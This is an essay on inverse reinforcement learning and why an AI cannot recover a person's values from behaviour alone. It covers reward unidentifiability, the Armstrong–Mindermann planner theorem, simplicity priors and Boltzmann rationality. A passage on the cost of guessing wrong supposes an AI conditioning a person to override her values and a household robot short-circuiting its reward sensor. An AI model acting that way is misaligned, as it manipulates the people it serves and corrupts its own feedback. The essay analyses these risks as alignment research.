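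Suppose Ines is always either at home or in a café. Each period, she can stay where she is or go to the other place, and she can get to the café on foot or by bus. Her policy is to go to the café, sometimes on foot and sometimes by bus, and to stay there. Her reward for each period is *c* if she ends it in the café and *h* if she ends it at home, and γ = 0.9.

If she sets out at once, her total is c + 0.9c + 0.81c + … = 10c. If she stays at home for one period first, her total is h + 0.9 × 10c = h + 9c. So setting out at once is optimal only if c ≥ h. Comparing a stay in the café with a brief trip home gives the same condition. An observer who watched her forever would learn that she likes the café at least as much as home, but not how much more she likes it.

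Ng and Russell's general condition makes this comparison for every state and action. In the notation of Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action *a*,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, P_π contains the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and P_a contains those under action *a*. The vector (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the total reward the person can expect from each state by following the policy. So the condition is that the person cannot gain by taking a different action once and then going back to the policy.

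Each comparison is a linear inequality, and usually many reward functions satisfy them all. The algorithm's designer has to supply a rule for choosing one, and that rule may be sensible, but it doesn't come from Ines. Ng and Russell favoured rewards that make the observed actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin and that are zero in most states. Amin and Singh call such rules heuristic.

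Inverse reinforcement learning can still be useful. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a system that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. The system had to rank more routes of the kind people already choose between every day.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

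Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two kinds. One, representational ambiguity, remains no matter how many environments the observer watches. If every state has the same reward, every policy is optimal, including the one Ines follows, so no experiment can rule out the possibility that she cares about nothing. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, also leaves behaviour unchanged in every environment, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities have the same free choice of origin and unit, which does no harm when only one person is involved.

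Experimental ambiguity arises because the observer hasn't seen the person in a revealing enough environment. Amin and Singh imagine a person in a maze who always takes the shortest route to a square *x*. It may be that only *x* is rewarding, or that a square *y* on the way is rewarding too, though less so, and the person passes through it whenever doing so adds no steps. The observer can find out by moving the walls. If the person goes to *y* when it is 4 steps away and *x* is 11, then *y* must be rewarding too.

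A further ambiguity appears when rewards depend on the whole step from one state to the next. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state *s*, and define a new reward by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Computer scientists call this potential shaping. Over a whole history, the γΦ(s′) that each step adds cancels the amount that the next step subtracts, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. Every course of action from that state gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

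Suppose Ines's true reward is 1 for each period in the café and 0 for each period at home. Setting Φ to 10 for the café and 0 for home gives these rewards:

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to home | 0 | 0 |
| Home to café | 1 | 10 |
| Café to café | 1 | 0 |
| Café to home | 0 | −10 |

With the true rewards, Ines enjoys being in the café, while with the shaped ones she enjoys arriving, hates leaving, and gets nothing from the hours in between. Both sets of rewards produce the same behaviour. Amin and Singh's rewards depend only on the state, so their division doesn't cover this case.

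Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged even in a new environment, as long as rewards attach to steps and the discount factor stays fixed. But many methods attach rewards to actions instead, and then shaping can change which policy looks best. In the shaped version, walking to the café and taking the bus there would each be worth 10. If the bus route changed so that the bus brought her back home, an AI using those action rewards would conclude that she should ride the bus for ever, collecting 10 each time for a discounted total of 100. Under her true rewards, she should walk. Rawat and Rust give the general result that shaped rewards that fit the same behaviour can predict different behaviour once the transition probabilities change.

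### Watching in more than one environment

Amin and Singh describe how an observer who can choose the environment freely can eliminate experimental ambiguity. The observer first finds the best and worst states by having the person choose between pairs of states. The observer then measures each remaining state with the standard gamble, except that the person really goes to the resulting state. Because the observer can test many states at once, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

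Amin and Singh consider an observer with such powers unrealistic. For a friendly AI, the best and worst states would be the best and worst possible worlds, and the person would have to be able to end up in either. They also simulated an observer who could only build walls in a maze of 100 squares, where the best square had a reward of 10. With a single maze, even the best method was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. Observers with several mazes could reduce such errors.

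Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out what two environments can settle. They considered an agent that randomises, taking better actions more often. Its behaviour is more informative than a perfect optimiser's, because the frequency of an action shows how much better it is than the others. Even so, one environment isn't enough. For any value *v*(s) that the observer cares to assign to each state, exactly one reward function *f* produces the observed policy π along with those values:

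f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

where λ measures how much the agent randomises and T gives the transition probabilities. So the data leave one number undetermined for each state. The agent may take an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads, and the policy reflects only the combination.

Cao and colleagues proved that an agent's policies in two environments together determine its rewards up to a constant, provided that the reward function is the same in both and the transition probabilities or discount factors differ in the right way. For people, it is hard to check that the reward function stays the same. A person who moves to another city may acquire new tastes, and the observer would treat the change as evidence about a single fixed reward function.

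More recent theorems mostly extend the result for a single environment. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the same limit. However rich the data are, they determine rewards for states and actions only up to shaping. Rewards that depend only on states can be determined more precisely, because shaping usually makes a state's reward depend on the action too. If the environment guarantees this, the rewards are determined up to a constant. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the limit from finite sets of states and actions to much more general spaces.

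A common remedy is to fix some rewards by assumption, for example by setting the reward of one action in each state to zero. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes how such a rule picks one reward function from the equivalent set. Rawat and Rust warn that the choice is far from harmless. They note that an action's reward can always be set to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This fits any behaviour of a randomising agent perfectly, but it amounts to assuming that people like whatever they usually do.

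How much the ambiguity matters depends on how the learned reward function is used. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, found that most of it is harmless if a machine only has to find an optimal policy in the environment where it learned the rewards. But they also proved that when rewards depend on the next state, a learned function can fit the original behaviour perfectly and still assign any expected reward to actions whose effects have changed. A powerful AI would change the effects of many actions. Rawat and Rust, however, cite work showing that certain predictions about new environments are the same for every reward function in the equivalent set. Still, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that removing all the ambiguity is unrealistic,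 except perhaps in very narrow domains.

### Beliefs and desires

So far the observer has known what Ines expects to happen. Usually an observer doesn't, and a choice then depends on two unknowns. Suppose Ines leaves her umbrella at home. If carrying it lowers her utility by 1, getting wet lowers her utility by *w*, and she thinks it will rain with probability *p*, she leaves it when *pw* is less than 1. She may think rain has a probability of 0.5 and hardly mind getting wet, with *w* = 1. Or she may hate getting wet, with *w* = 10, and think rain has a probability of only 0.05. In both cases *pw* is 0.5. If she likes getting wet, *w* is negative and she leaves the umbrella whatever she expects.

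If she hates getting wet, a helpful AI would tell her about an approaching storm, but if she likes rain, it wouldn't need to. Her umbrella choice alone doesn't show which kind of help she needs.

To infer preferences from choices, economists often assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. An observer who assumed that Fred knew which box held the diamond would have to conclude from his choice of box A that he preferred an empty box.

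An observer can also assume what people value and infer their beliefs from their choices. Rawat and Rust describe research that did this with professional tennis players, recovering their beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chances of winning a game. The researchers assumed that a player gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, and placed some restrictions on the form of the beliefs. The assumption about rewards is reasonable in tennis, but an observer trying to find out what Ines values can't start by assuming the answer.

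*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that a learned reward can absorb the effects of beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. A commuter who doesn't know about a train service may look like someone who dislikes trains. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats behaviour as only partly determining an agent's model of the world, so the observer cannot simply learn the commuter's beliefs from behaviour first.

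In a theory published in 1954, Leonard Savage tried to recover probabilities and utilities together. People rank acts, and each act fixes an outcome for every way the world might turn out. If their rankings satisfy his axioms, they behave as if they were maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities. To find Ines's probability of rain, the observer offers her a choice between £10 if it rains tomorrow and £10 if it stays dry. If she is indifferent, she must think rain has a probability of 1/2.

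This works only if £10 is worth the same to her in both kinds of weather. Suppose it is worth twice as much in the rain, when she needs a taxi. Economists call this state-dependent utility. She will then be indifferent if she thinks the probability of rain is 1/3, because 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1. For any set of choices, we can halve the probability of rain, double the utility of every outcome in the rain, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1 without changing the ranking of the acts.

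Savage's axioms require Ines to rank outcomes in the same order whatever the weather, but they don't determine how much each outcome is worth to her in each kind of weather. The probabilities he derived are unique only because he also stipulated that the utilities stay the same. Robert Aumann objected to this in a 1971 letter to Savage, in which he described a man whose beloved wife is gravely ill. The man may prefer a bet that pays if she lives to a bet on a coin toss with the same prize. He may prefer it just because he would have little use for the money if she died, even if he doesn't think she is likely to live.

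Describing outcomes more finely, as Broome proposes, would restore a single utility for each outcome, but Savage's method would then require Ines to rank getting "£10 while it rains" on a dry day. The observer could ask her how likely she thinks rain is, but would then be relying on her answers again.

### Options nobody has faced

Choices also provide no information about options that a person never gets to choose. Skalse and colleagues showed this for states that nobody can reach in the environment where the learning takes place. The rewards for those states can take any value without affecting behaviour there. Ines's basket of 7 coffees and 7 cakes was a milder case, since her purchases put some limits on its utility.

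Researchers usually fill the gaps by describing options in terms of features, such as a route's length and hilliness, and assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of them. They can then use a traveller's past trips to rank roads the traveller has never used. This is reasonable when new options resemble old ones. But suppose one utility function rises with every additional year of healthy life, and another rises until the age of 150 and then falls. Both fit every choice anyone has made about living longer, because nobody has been able to live past 150. An AI that could give people 800 healthy years would do so if it were maximizing the first function, but not the second.

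Even closely spaced observations don't solve the problem by themselves. Chambers and colleagues studied an experimenter who offers a person more and more pairs of options, so that the tested options eventually come as close as anybody likes to every possible option. They assumed that the person's preference is continuous, meaning it doesn't jump between neighbouring options. If the experimenter had all of the infinitely many answers at once, they would know the preference exactly.

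With any finite number of answers, the estimate can be completely wrong. In one example from Chambers and colleagues, the person always prefers larger numbers between 0 and 1, and the experimenter never offers 0 or 1. However many answers the experimenter collects, some continuous preference fits all of them but ranks 0 above 1, because it can reverse between the largest number tested and 1. They also proved that the experimenter can keep choosing estimates that fit every answer but get closer and closer to complete indifference.

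The remedy is to assume an order that the person's preferences must respect, for example that more money is better than less. If both the true preference and the estimates respect this order, the estimates converge on the true preference under fairly general conditions. Utility functions are harder to recover, because only suitably chosen ones converge. Chambers and colleagues accept the assumption for money and ordinary goods, but think it unreasonable for options such as schools, because it would require everyone to rank the schools the same way. World-states are more like schools than like money. A designer could require that longer healthy lives always make a world better, but would then be writing that part of the utility function.

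## Separating what a person values from the mistakes they make

An observer who assumes that Ines always picks the best available option will treat her mistakes as things she wanted. If she misses a train because she misread the timetable, the observer concludes that she likes waiting on platforms. The observer needs to separate her values from her mistakes, but nobody has a general way to do that, even given a record of what she would do in every situation.

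### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano posed the problem with every practical obstacle removed. In his version, an AI has unlimited computing power and a table of Ines's complete policy, which lists every sequence of observations she could ever make and what she would do in response to each. The AI's task is to find some reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano called this the easy goal inference problem and thought it was wide open. He expected it to be very hard even for a person in a toy universe who makes fairly simple decisions.

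An AI with the table can already predict Ines perfectly, but if it always follows the table, it will imitate her and miss the same trains. To do better than Ines, it has to depart from the table where she makes mistakes, and it can identify those places only with a model of her errors. That is why Christiano called the error model "the main affair".

In narrow domains, a simple model of human error is often good enough. If Ines takes a wrong turn while driving to the airport, almost everyone would agree that she made a mistake, because her destination is obvious. Christiano thought this approach probably wouldn't work for designing a city or running a company, where people disagree about the goal as well as how to reach it.

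Researchers mostly model human error as random noise added to otherwise sensible choices, but human decisions come from a complicated mix of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. Christiano thought that any principled answer to what the brain is optimising would most likely be something like reproductive success, which few people would want an AI to maximise for them. He doubted that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be any easier than describing all of their behaviour. Progress in cognitive science might solve the problem, but he thought it was more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

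### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot solve the problem. They described a person as having two hidden parts. The reward function R scores each action in each state. The planner *p* takes a reward function and produces a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. If π is the policy that the observer sees, then

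p(R) = π

Any planner and reward function that together satisfy this equation are compatible with the person's behaviour. The observer in this setting already knows π and the environment perfectly, so can learn nothing more by watching.

Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. To prove it, take any policy π and any reward function R, and let *p* be a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π, even if R rewards something unrelated to the person's behavior. The planner is almost as unconstrained, because any planner that can produce π does so from some reward function and therefore belongs to a compatible pair.

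In the previous section, where the observer knew that Ines made no mistakes, watching her in more environments narrowed down the possible reward functions. Watching her in more environments may not help here, because a planner can contain a different bias for each one.

Suppose Ines always chooses cake over salad. Here are four pairs that predict this, along with how an AI would stock her kitchen to maximise the reward function in each.

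| Planner | Reward function | What the AI buys |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the higher reward | Cake 1, salad 0 | Cake |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lower reward | Cake −1, salad 0 | Salad |
| Indifferent: takes cake whatever the rewards are | Cake 0, salad 0 | Anything or nothing |
| Impulsive: counts only the reward at the table | Cake 2 now and −3 later, salad 1 now and 1 later | Salad |

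The impulsive planner compares only immediate rewards, so it chooses cake, which gives 2, over salad, which gives 1, although cake's total reward is −1 and salad's is 2. A friend of Ines might believe that she likes cake, or that she would be happier with salad but can't resist cake. No friend would believe the anti-rational explanation, that she chooses whatever she values least, but it predicts her choices just as well.

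More observations of Ines's behaviour don't settle whether she is impulsive or planning rationally. If she asks for salad every morning and still takes cake every evening, the impulsive explanation seems more likely. But a rational planner would do the same if her reward function rewarded asking for salad in the morning and eating cake in the evening. That would be an odd thing to want, but the observer needs some reason other than her behaviour to call it odd.

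### The cost of guessing wrong

If an AI can't identify the reward function, looking for a policy that does reasonably well under every possible one can't work very well. Armstrong and Mindermann showed this using a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). The measure is regret, which is how much less reward a policy earns than the best possible policy would have.

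The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Suppose that under R the AI's total reward could range from m to M, and that its policy earns G. Its regret is M − G. Under −R, the best possible total is −m and the AI earns −G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of that. M − m is also the regret of the worst possible policy under R. So for any policy, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

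In the kitchen, an AI that always buys cake gets nothing of value if only salad has value. If it alternates between cake and salad, it loses half of the attainable value whichever one has value. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the same result for an agent that moves between two states when only one has value and the agent doesn't know which. No policy has a better worst case than alternating.

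Everitt and colleagues studied machines whose reward signal may be wrong. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then registers the maximum reward. If any kind of error is possible, the robot can't rule out that the shower reading is correct and all its other readings are wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann treat human behaviour the same way, as a signal that an unknown process may have distorted.

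The bound covers the worst case and holds only if no reward function has been ruled out. It doesn't mean that a sensible guess about Ines will be wrong half the time. The proof depends on R and −R being equally acceptable, so it fails if the observer may assume that people seldom try to get what they least want.

A wrong split between values and mistakes is especially dangerous when the AI can change the person's behaviour. Ines's policy includes what she would do after seeing a manipulative advertisement or receiving a drug. Suppose an AI could condition her to spend her days ringing a bell. Two explanations would fit everything she does. One is that she is rational and, once conditioned, values ringing the bell. The other is that her values haven't changed and the AI has overridden them.

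Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an AI might override Ines even if it thought the bell explanation very unlikely. Suppose it gives that explanation a probability of 1% and expects a reward of 10 if it leaves her alone. Because ringing a bell is so easy, overriding her would earn 2,000 if she would then value it, and nothing if she wouldn't. The expected reward from overriding her is 0.01 × 2,000 = 20, which is more than 10, so the AI overrides her. They compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous prize outweighs everything else.

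Even an AI that was certain of the right reward function would gain by taking decisions away from Ines whenever she was likely to make a mistake. She may care about making her own decisions, but the AI would respect that only if the reward function included it.

### Choosing the simplest explanation

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. An observer could apply it here by choosing the planner and reward function that can be written together as the shortest program, the pair with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity. This might rule out the anti-rational Ines and the pigeon-lover because they are needlessly complicated.

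Armstrong and Mindermann found three pairs that don't drop out. They called them degenerate.

- The indifferent planner produces π from any reward function, and the reward is always 0. Ines wants nothing and does what she does anyway.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 for whatever π would do and 0 for everything else. Ines wants to do exactly what she does.
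- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 for whatever π would do and 0 for everything else. Ines hates everything she does, and does it because she hates it.

The degenerate pairs are simple because each can be built from the simplest compatible pair with little extra code. Suppose the simplest compatible pair takes a program of a million bits. Applying its planner to its reward function gives π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent planner, those lines amount to "ignore the reward and do what π does". If they take 200 bits, the degenerate pair has a complexity of at most 1,000,200 bits, which is within 200 bits of the minimum.

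The opposite reward function is a problem too. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that reverses the signs of the rewards it receives and then does what *p* would do. Then (−*p*)(−R) = *p*(R) = π, so if (*p*, R) fits Ines's behaviour, (−*p*, −R) does too. The second program is the first with two minus signs added. The impulsive explanation of the cake therefore has an almost equally simple counterpart in which health is bad for Ines and lasting illness is good. An AI that maximised this reward function would try to make her ill.

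A small difference in length can matter, though. Simplicity priors commonly halve an explanation's weight for each extra bit, so a program that is 20 bits longer starts with about a millionth of the shorter one's weight. If the minus signs always added 20 bits, we could use Occam's razor to reject the reversed Ines. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result limits only the size of the difference, and doesn't establish which program is shorter. In a programming language whose basic operation finds the lowest value instead of the highest, the reversed pair may be shorter.

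The argument depends on the choice of language. One could design a language in which the correct pair is written as the single symbol 0 and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Occam's razor would then select the correct pair, but only because the designer already knew which one it was. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore proved their results for languages in which simple operations, such as adding a minus sign or finding the highest of several values, take only short programs. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, but nobody has settled which languages are reasonable in general.

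Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting the time a program takes to run would penalise the greedy pair, which has to evaluate π once for every possible action, but the indifferent pair would still score well because it evaluates π only once. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone would favour the indifferent pair, whose reward function is 0, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone would favour the greedy one. One could instead require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, but Armstrong and Mindermann argued that a degenerate pair can meet this condition by using the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in others.

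### What the simplicity argument leaves open

These results show that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but not that the reasonable pair, the one that matches human judgement about Ines's values and mistakes, is much more complex. If the shortest program that predicts Ines works by computing her real values and then applying her real biases, the reasonable pair may be the simplest. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to contain that program.

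Armstrong and Mindermann conjectured that the reasonable pair is more complex, and gave three informal arguments. First, a reasonable pair must contain a lot of detail. It has to specify how far each of Ines's decisions falls short of being rational, including why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Second, human judgements about rationality depend on culture, personality and how the question is phrased, so a reasonable pair also contains information about the person making the judgement. Third, people have tried for thousands of years to find a simple account of human rationality and haven't succeeded.

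The detail alone doesn't support the conjecture, because Ines's policy is also extremely detailed, and any pair that predicts it must be at least about as complex. The failure to find a simple account is only weak evidence, since people have also failed to find the shortest program for many other things. The argument from judgement is better. If two informed people can know everything Ines would do and still disagree about which of her choices are mistakes, then picking out either view requires information beyond her policy, which makes the pair longer.

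NeurIPS 2018, a machine-learning conference, published its reviews alongside the paper. In the draft the reviewers read, the argument required the facts about Ines's biases to add a certain amount of complexity to her policy. One reviewer called this a strong assumption without a justification, but found it convincing after reading the response to the reviews. The same reviewer thought the regret bound added little to the theorem by Everitt and colleagues, and saw the work on simplicity as the main contribution. Another complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on people.

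The conjecture seems plausible, but the case against relying on Occam's razor doesn't depend on it entirely. Two physical theories that differ only by a pair of cancelling minus signs make the same predictions, so a physicist can use either. The pairs (*p*, R) and (−*p*, −R) also make the same predictions, but an AI uses only the reward function, so the minus sign decides whether it helps Ines or harms her. Anyone who wants to rely on simplicity would have to show that the reasonable pair is the simplest by a clear margin, which nobody has done.

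### A utility function for any behaviour

The greedy pair also explains why people sometimes claim that every agent maximises some utility function. Any agent, and even a stone lying still, maximises the function that gives 1 for doing what it does and 0 for anything else.

The Allais paradox doesn't refute this claim. Many people's choices in the paradox fit no utility function over amounts of money. But a trivial function of this kind can also depend on the action and the situation, so it can assign higher utility to taking lottery A in one choice and lottery D in the other.

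The trivial function is no use to an AI meant to help Ines. It contains the same information as the policy, and it counts everything she does as perfect. Whether her kitchen holds cake, salad or nothing, she gets the highest score for doing whatever she would do there. We can learn something about Ines's values from a utility function only if it is limited to certain features of the world, such as her health or her enjoyment. Her behaviour doesn't determine which features those should be.

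### Is and ought

Armstrong and Mindermann regarded their result as an instance of David Hume's problem of is and ought. Hume argued that no collection of facts about how things are implies how they ought to be without some further assumption. In the same way, the facts about what Ines does don't imply what her reward function is without an assumption about her planner. They put this in terms of probability:

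P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. To judge how well a reward function explains her behaviour, the observer needs P(*p*), the probability of each planner before seeing what she does.

Suppose the observer first thinks Ines is equally likely to prefer cake or salad, and considers only the rational and anti-rational planners. If the observer gives the rational planner a probability of 99%, then seeing her take cake makes it 99% likely that she prefers cake. If the observer gives each planner 50%, seeing her take cake leaves the probability at 50%. A thousand more choices wouldn't change either figure, because the same planner makes all of them.

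The problem remains even when the observer knows exactly how an agent works. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong described a machine with two buttons, B(0) and B(1). It presses B(0) repeatedly until someone outside presses a third button, X, which makes it switch to B(1). Each further press of X makes it switch again. The machine's whole program fits several descriptions of its values. The machine could value pressing B(0), with X acting like coercive brain surgery. It could really value B(1), with X freeing it from annoying social obligations. Or X could change which button gives it pleasure.

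A commenter thought the example should have included how the buttons affect the agent's evolutionary fitness. If pressing B(1) lowers its fitness, then X damages it, and the first description is best. That would settle the matter only for someone who already accepts fitness as the standard. Christiano's remark about reproductive success suggests that most people wouldn't accept that standard for themselves.

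The parallel with Hume is inexact, because "Ines wants salad" sounds like a fact about her mind, whereas Hume was concerned with what people ought to do. Perhaps there is a fact about what she wants that doesn't show up in her behaviour. The parallel is closer for mistakes. Calling her choice of cake a mistake means that she should have chosen differently by some standard, and a list of her choices doesn't include one.

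*We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* proposes to bridge the gap by treating the rewards people feel as evidence about their values. A feeling can have other explanations, though. Someone who feels disgust at a dish of insects may at first conclude that they don't value it. Then they remember that they automatically recoil from putting any insect in their mouth, so the disgust is weak evidence about this dish, and they partly reverse the conclusion. This seems a fair description of how people learn about themselves, but it assumes that felt reward is evidence of value and that the person can tell which feelings to discount, and a record of their behaviour doesn't supply either assumption.

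### How people read one another

A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that people constantly work out what others want, and that markets and relationships depend on it. This may seem strange if behaviour doesn't reveal values. When Ines waves at a waiter, for example, he doesn't consider that she might want him to stay away.

Armstrong and Mindermann replied that their theorem also applies to people. Since people can interpret one another, and often agree, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann called these normative assumptions because they include beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People apply them easily without being able to state them, much as they can recognise a face without being able to describe how.

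This is a good reply. People's success in reading each other suggests that some set of assumptions is good enough for everyday life, so the theorem doesn't show that the inference is hopeless in general. But another commenter thought people succeed mainly because they spend time with others like themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People can also check their readings only when they get some response. If the waiter misunderstands Ines, she can wave him away, but nobody can check this way whether he understands what she would want for the world in a thousand years.

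### Writing the assumptions down

Some of the assumptions look easy to state. One reader of Armstrong's post described picking up a knife in his kitchen. He could have stabbed himself, but he made a sandwich. He thought this single observation was enough to reject an anti-rational planner, and that a few more obvious constraints like it might make the inference work.

But the sandwich alone doesn't rule out the anti-rational planner, since an anti-rational person who wanted to be stabbed would also make one. The sandwich counts against that explanation only because everyone already assumes that people rarely want to stab themselves. This assumption is very safe, and an AI should certainly have it. Armstrong answered that such assumptions eliminate many reward functions but leave a huge number, many of them simpler than the reasonable one. He suspected that anyone who kept adding examples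 until only the reasonable one was left would in effect have written it by hand.

The reader then proposed a rule for scoring pairs. A pair scores well if it predicts what people do, if its reward function gives high reward to what they do and low reward to what they avoid, and if both its parts are simple. This would exclude the anti-rational planner. But if the rule gives much weight to rewarding what people do, their mistakes count as valuable too, and the rule moves closer to favouring the greedy pair. Another commenter asked how to express the assumption that people are good at getting what they want. If human activity made a terrible future more likely than random behaviour would, the AI might conclude that people want that future.

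Researchers have written down more specific assumptions. *More Than Irrational* (2025), for example, treats much apparently irrational behaviour as a rational response to missing or false memories. An assistant that uses this model would infer that Ines made a wasted trip to the shops because she had forgotten something, not because she likes walking. That explanation is often right, but somebody has to decide that forgetting is a limitation, not part of what she wants. Rawat and Rust see the same trade-off throughout economics and machine learning, where models can predict accurately in new situations if their assumptions are about right, but the assumptions are hard to verify.

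A weaker assumption about a person's mistakes is less likely to be wrong, but it lets an observer learn less about what the person values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning what to do, and assumes only that their average losses from poor choices shrink towards zero over time. An observer can then work out which action the person values most in each situation, but cannot in general tell how the other actions compare. If Ines tries everything on a menu and settles on cake, the observer learns that she likes cake best, but not whether she would prefer salad or soup if the cake ran out.

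### Learning the assumptions from data

A machine might also learn how people plan, so nobody would need to list their biases. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this with simulated people who moved around a 14-by-14 grid with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Some planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or biased in other ways. A neural network had to learn both how they planned and what the rewards were.

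Researchers first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This wasn't enough, because an anti-rational planner can also plan the same way everywhere. They then tried two further assumptions. The first was that people are close to optimal, so they trained a neural network to imitate an optimal agent before training it on human behaviour. The second was that the observer already knows the rewards for some of the tasks.

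The table below compares the methods on a simulated person who was in fact optimal. The researchers tested the predictions in new grids, with the same rewards but with the walls moved. The last column shows how much of the available reward an AI would earn by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards.

| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Reward obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Learn planner and rewards together from scratch | 72.4% | 2.6% |
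| Learn both, starting from an optimal planner | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Assume an exact optimal planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The method that predicted the person best was almost useless for finding out what the person wanted, while the method that predicted worst was the best for finding this out. None of the methods could predict almost perfectly, because several actions are often equally good. But their ranking still supports Christiano's claim that accurate prediction doesn't separate values from mistakes, since any compatible pair predicts well, including pairs with useless reward functions.

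The exact optimal planner did so well because its assumption was true in this case. For a simulated person who was nearly optimal but chose with some random noise, the same method obtained only 8.7% of the reward. Averaged over all the simulated people, a network that learned from known rewards obtained 89.5%, while the same kind of network obtained 67.0% when it assumed that everyone is optimal. So learning can help, but somebody has to supply an assumption first. These were simple simulations, and Shah and colleagues didn't test the methods on real people.

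Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) took the use of known rewards further in *Supervised Reward Inference*. They accept that behaviour alone can't determine a reward function. Their system learns directly from many examples that pair a person's behaviour with the correct rewards, without modelling the planner. It can then learn from gestures and failed attempts as well as from successful actions. They proved that, with enough data, the method approaches the best possible inference from the behaviour. On simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards from badly flawed demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed.

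The proof requires that people behave the same way in the examples as when the system is in use, and that the examples are labelled correctly. In a laboratory, an experimenter can tell people to move a block to a certain place and label the reward accordingly, assuming they are trying to follow the instruction. To label Ines's choices about cake, somebody would already have to know whether she is better off with it. She could label her own choices, but labelling is also behaviour, and treating her labels as correct is another normative assumption. That assumption may be reasonable for cake, because she has had plenty of practice with such choices. For whole possible worlds, nobody could supply labels that other people would have reason to trust.

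## Assuming a model of human error

An observer can assume a planner for Ines instead of trying to discover hers. Most research on inverse reinforcement learning does this. The researcher writes down a formula for how people turn rewards into choices, including how they make mistakes, and then looks for the rewards that best explain the choices under that formula. This avoids the impossibility result because it leaves only one planner to consider. But no formula describes real people exactly, and wherever Ines departs from it, the researcher ends up treating the difference as information about what she values.

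### Boltzmann rationality

The most common formula is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. The probability that a person chooses option *a* is

P(a) ∝ exp(βU(a))

where U(a) is the option's utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. If β is 0, they choose at random, and as β grows, they come closer to always choosing the best. When choices affect later ones, U(a) stands for the total reward the person can expect if they take the action and then behave optimally.

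With two options, the formula implies that

P(a) / P(b) = exp(β(U(a) − U(b)))

Suppose Ines is on a diet. Every morning the office kitchen offers doughnuts and apples, and in ten days she takes a doughnut eight times. The ratio of the probabilities is 4, so the observer concludes that

U(doughnut) − U(apple) = ln 4 / β ≈ 1.39 / β

Ines may have told everyone that she wants to stop eating doughnuts, and she may regret each one, but the formula has no term for either fact. The formula counts the two mornings when she took an apple as her mistakes. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because 800 doughnuts in 1,000 days would give the same estimate and make the observer more confident in it.

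The formula handles some errors well, such as carelessness. If Ines preferred the apple by 1 but sometimes carelessly picked the wrong one, then with β = 1 she would take the doughnut about 27% of the time, and the observer would correctly infer that she prefers the apple by 1. But temptation pulls her towards the doughnut every morning. If it adds 2.39 to the doughnut's appeal while she is in the kitchen, the doughnut's net appeal relative to the apple is −1 + 2.39 = 1.39, and the observer counts all of it as value.

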